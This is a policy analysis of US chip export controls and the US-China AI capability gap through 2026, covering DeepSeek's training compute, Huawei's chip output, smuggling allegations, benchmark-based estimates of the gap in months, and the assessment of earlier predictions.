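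In the meantime DeepSeek released two improved versions of V3, V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. They started from V3's weights and added fewer than 2 trillion tokens of basic training to the original 14.8 trillion. The V3.2 paper states that the model has less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek used fewer operations to train it, and that DeepSeek planned to fix this with more computing power. DeepSeek did use more computing power for the later stage, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. That stage took more than a tenth as much as basic training, compared with about a twentieth for R1.

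V3.2 also needs less computation for long texts. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one. V3.2 scores the earlier tokens with a small, low-compute network, then makes the full comparison with only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. That is less than 2 percent of a 128,000-token text.

V4 Pro followed in April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them on each token, and learned from about 32 trillion tokens. The Diffusion Rule's formula gives:

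6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

That is nearly three times as many operations as V3 took. If DeepSeek's training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, the rate McGuire estimates for leading runs, it would have grown almost sevenfold in those 16 months. V4 used less than a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 nine months before V4, though it labels that figure speculative.

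American officials and journalists have repeatedly accused DeepSeek of using banned chips:

- **June 2025:** a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used H800s it acquired lawfully.
- **December 2025:** The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had installed them in data centers abroad, waited for inspectors to leave, and then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such a scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no proof.
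- **February 2026:** a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew.

None of these accounts came with evidence that outsiders could check, and V4's size doesn't settle the matter either. At the speed DeepSeek reached in 2024, the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated it had could have done V4's pretraining in about a month. DeepSeek therefore did not need smuggled Blackwells to train a model of this size, though it could have used them for experiments, for reinforcement learning, or to finish sooner.

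### Huawei's output and China's share of computing power

Kessler's estimate that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 now looks far too low. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis put the year's output at about 800,000, and the market research firm IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China. Part of the difference may be that Kessler meant only chips that Chinese factories could produce from start to finish, whereas Huawei could also use the nearly three million dies that TSMC had illicitly made for it. Each 910C uses two dies, so that stock was enough for more than 1.4 million 910Cs.

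The higher figure affects several earlier comparisons. If all 800,000 chips had been 910Cs, they would have equaled about 630,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, four times the total based on Kessler's number. The critics' case against the H20 becomes weaker:

| | 900,000 H20s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs (Kessler) | 800,000 Ascend 910Cs (SemiAnalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, in H100s | 135,000 | 158,000 | 633,000 |
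| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 1,070,000 | 190,000 | 764,000 |

By SemiAnalysis's figure, the H20s would have added about a fifth to the arithmetic speed that Huawei supplied in 2025. They would still have more than doubled the memory bandwidth, and bandwidth was always the stronger objection. By the same figure, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would equal about one year of Huawei's output, not four.

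A high figure for 2025 does not mean later figures will be higher, because Huawei was using up stock it could not replace. TSMC draws the finest patterns on a chip with machines that China has never been able to buy. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, has to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

Memory may be the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted exports of those stacks to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had by then stockpiled enough for about 1.6 million chips. It expected CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to produce around 2 million stacks in 2026:

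2,000,000 / 8 = 250,000 chips

Huawei responded with the Ascend 950PR, which uses a cheaper memory of Huawei's own design. Huawei intended the chip partly for reading prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating text. At its announced speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, it has a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about a third less than the 910C's. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them that year. Their combined TPP would equal that of about 380,000 H100s, less than the total for Huawei's 2025 chips by SemiAnalysis's count, although Huawei would also make other models in 2026.

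Even generous estimates of Huawei's output leave it far behind Nvidia. McGuire forecast that Huawei's chips would have 5 percent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, falling mainly because Nvidia's chips were improving faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. They count computing power by location, so a Blackwell chip that Alibaba rents in Malaysia does not raise China's share.

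### The gap in months

People usually describe the American lead as the time between the release of an American model and that of an equally good Chinese one. But models come out every few weeks or months and rarely have identical scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lead. An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model that scores just below it, which overstates the gap, or with the one just above it, which understates the gap. The third way is to fit a line to each country's results and compare the lines.

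Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3, which is between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6), released four months earlier, and o1 (142.7), released one month earlier. So in January 2025 DeepSeek was between one and four months behind OpenAI.

By July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 had reached 145.3 in Epoch's table, slightly above the late March version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put Qwen3 about four months behind. Chinese scores then stopped rising. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December, when the best American model was at 154. The gap had doubled to eight months in five months. Since 2023 it has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Each model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, or two to three months of progress, so the gap probably did widen, but the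 size of the change is imprecise.

The other main source is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, which tested R1 and V3.1 in September 2025. It did not estimate the gap in months, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the DeepSeek models on almost every test and solved over 20 percent more software and cybersecurity tasks.

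CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro on nine tests in five subjects. It used a statistical method that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, with the chance of success depending on the difference between the two. V4 Pro performed level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results had implied a gap of two months.

The two sets of tests differ in ways that favor CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some were private, so no developer could have trained on their questions. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. On the other hand, CAISI belongs to a department with a stake in the answer, and Lutnick greeted the 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also cannot check the private tests.

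| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public) | 46% | 79% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench, non-public) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

These results help explain why other sources describe the two countries as nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the gap at 2.7 percent, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports an estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence. A gap in percent depends heavily on how hard the questions are. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead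 of V4:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if V4 solves it half the time. But if V4 solves a task 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve on that by less than 5 percentage points. Models with very different abilities will therefore get similar scores on a test of easy tasks.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. People who voted on anonymous answers ranked it above Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until a month earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only cybersecurity. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best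 American models reached step 28.5. K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The votes and the tests measured different abilities, and K3 may well have been close to the best at writing answers that people like.

The table gives the gap at each date.

| Date | Source | Chinese model | Months behind |
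|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Epoch | DeepSeek R1 | 1 to 4 |
| July 2025 | Epoch | Alibaba Qwen3 | About 4 |
| December 2025 | Epoch | DeepSeek V3.2 | About 8 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | Zhipu GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| October 2026, cybersecurity only | Epoch | Best open-weight model | 6 to 7 |

The June figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity it was only four months behind. The October figure comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch's general index since January 2026. Because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, that average suggests a somewhat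 smaller gap between Chinese and American models than CAISI found.

All these comparisons use the dates when models became publicly known. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, argued that China was no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its example was a new Zhipu model that an American developer had found comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months before. That gap is only a month shorter than six, and the greater difference is that Zhipu published its model's weights. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

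The tests also gave new evidence on efficiency. In September 2025 an American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, so American developers had quickly caught up on price. By May 2026 DeepSeek was ahead again, with V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. But prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency. The House Homeland Security Committee said leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and had help from state funds and subsidized computing power.

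### Shortages, sales and investment

Chinese developers kept saying they lacked chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Lin said American companies could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while Alibaba needed most of its own to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment than planned because the supply of AI chips was limited. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it said a shortage of high-end computing power limited how many users it could serve, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity.

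Chinese companies' purchases and the prices they paid are better evidence of a shortage than their complaints. A company may complain because it wants subsidies or import permits, and American developers complain of shortages too. Alibaba's subsidiary ordered hundreds of Blackwell systems in Singapore, and the price of an H200 server in China tripled within a year. Both suggest a real shortage, but from August 2025 Beijing was partly responsible for it. Tencent could have had more H20s that autumn if Chinese officials had not discouraged it from buying them.

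Chinese chipmakers did well while Nvidia was largely shut out:

- Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier.
- Moore Threads, founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised 8 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in December 2025, and its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day.
- Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to the *Financial Times*.

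IDC estimated that Chinese companies supplied about 41 percent of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025, by unit count. Huang had predicted this effect and, judged by sales alone, he was right. But $12 billion is only about 12 days of Nvidia's data-center revenue at its mid-2026 rate.

The extra money will matter if it buys more production. Cambricon and Huawei both depend on the few Chinese factories that can make advanced chips, so for now Cambricon's orders at SMIC can take capacity from Huawei. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that new plants for Huawei were due to open by the end of 2026, part of an effort to triple China's output of AI chips. If the plants work well, the companies that profited from Nvidia's absence will have customers, software and capital ready. But a shortage of machines or memory at the plants would keep those companies from growing much, even though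 investors have bid up their shares.

### Why the gap was not larger

China's limited computing power should have put it further behind than it was. The United States has about 7.2 times as much of the world's AI computing power as China. If each country's best model used the same share of its total, a Chinese developer would have to wait for better methods to halve the necessary computing power almost three times. At eight months for each halving, a rate that Egan also cites, that takes nearly two years:

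8 months × log₂(7.2) ≈ 23 months

The measured gap is about a third of that. The calculation is crude, since no company trains a single model on all of a country's chips, but it suggests that something besides the chips in China was helping Chinese developers.

One likely cause is the use of American models' outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities that developers extracted from American models through fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. DeepSeek conducted only about 150,000 of those exchanges.

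Even 150,000 exchanges could matter. They are trivial next to the 32 trillion tokens of V4's basic training, but DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 would be almost a fifth of a collection that size. The exchanges may also have covered the skills that were hardest to teach. Still, evidence of copying doesn't show how good DeepSeek's model would have been without it. Anthropic and the committees also had reasons to stress the copying, since both wanted stricter policies toward China.

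Copying would also help explain the size of the gap. A developer cannot learn from an American model until it can use one, and then needs some months to collect the outputs, train and test. Chinese developers would therefore stay several months behind even with plenty of chips, but could avoid falling years behind when chips were scarce. Ordinary imitation has a similar effect, because it is cheaper to repeat what others have shown to be possible.

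*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If American companies manage to block this copying and the gap grows soon afterward, while the supply of chips stays the same, that would point to copying as a major source of Chinese progress.

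Stockpiles, smuggling and rentals abroad also gave Chinese companies more computing power than the controls were meant to allow. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of smuggled chips passed through Malaysia. Tests of V4's ability cannot show whether DeepSeek used stockpiled, smuggled or rented chips to build it.

Controls with fewer leaks would therefore probably have produced a larger gap. Opponents can reply that tighter controls would also have forced developers to get Ascend chips working sooner. DeepSeek's failed attempt partly supports this, because the company could return to Nvidia chips when it had trouble with the Ascends. But Huawei's output was limited either way, so developers would have gained little in 2025 and 2026 by trying harder to use its chips.

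Finally, it is hard to isolate the effect of any single policy, because Washington and Beijing both kept changing their rules for the H20 and the H200. A developer may need a year or more to acquire chips, plan a model and train it, so each model in the table above reflects several sets of rules. The gap widened in late 2025, a few months after the H20 ban, but the ban may not have been the cause. DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend chips and Beijing's campaign against Nvidia came in the same months, and the H20 was already a weak training chip.

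### How the predictions of 2025 turned out

| Prediction | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers would stay more efficient | Opponents of controls | Mixed: behind on price in September 2025, ahead in May 2026 |
| Controls would not keep China from strong models | Opponents | Held, with a delay of months |
| Shutting out Nvidia would help Chinese chipmakers | Opponents | Held for sales and investment, partly because of Beijing's own policy |
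| A shortage of chips would hamper Chinese companies | Supporters of controls | Held |
| Huawei could not replace American chips abroad | Supporters | Held, though officials underestimated its output |
| The American lead would widen | Supporters | Held in late 2025, then stopped |
| China would make leading chips of its own | Opponents | Too early to judge |
| Controls would matter most once AI needed millions of chips | Supporters | Too early to judge |

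The supporters' prediction about the American lead is their most important and the hardest to judge. Egan wrote in July 2025 that the gap should widen if technical trends held and the controls took effect. It widened almost at once, from about four months to eight, but was around six in tests from mid-2026. So far, China has not fallen steadily further behind, but R1 has not proved to be the beginning of parity either, since no later Chinese model in these tests has come clearly closer to the best American one than R1 did.

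A lead of six to eight months offers little protection against a model that helps criminals break into banks. By the autumn of 2026, a model with the level of hacking ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release that spring was available as a free download. Opponents of the controls had argued that they could not prevent this, and supporters such as Amodei had mostly promised a lead, not that the controls would deny access permanently.

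Events in 2026 and 2027 may settle the open predictions. Amodei argued that controls would matter most in those years, when AI would take millions of chips, and Chinese developers had not yet tried to train a model on that scale. Huawei will also run out of its stock of foreign dies and memory, perhaps in 2027. Its output after that will show what Chinese factories can make by themselves.
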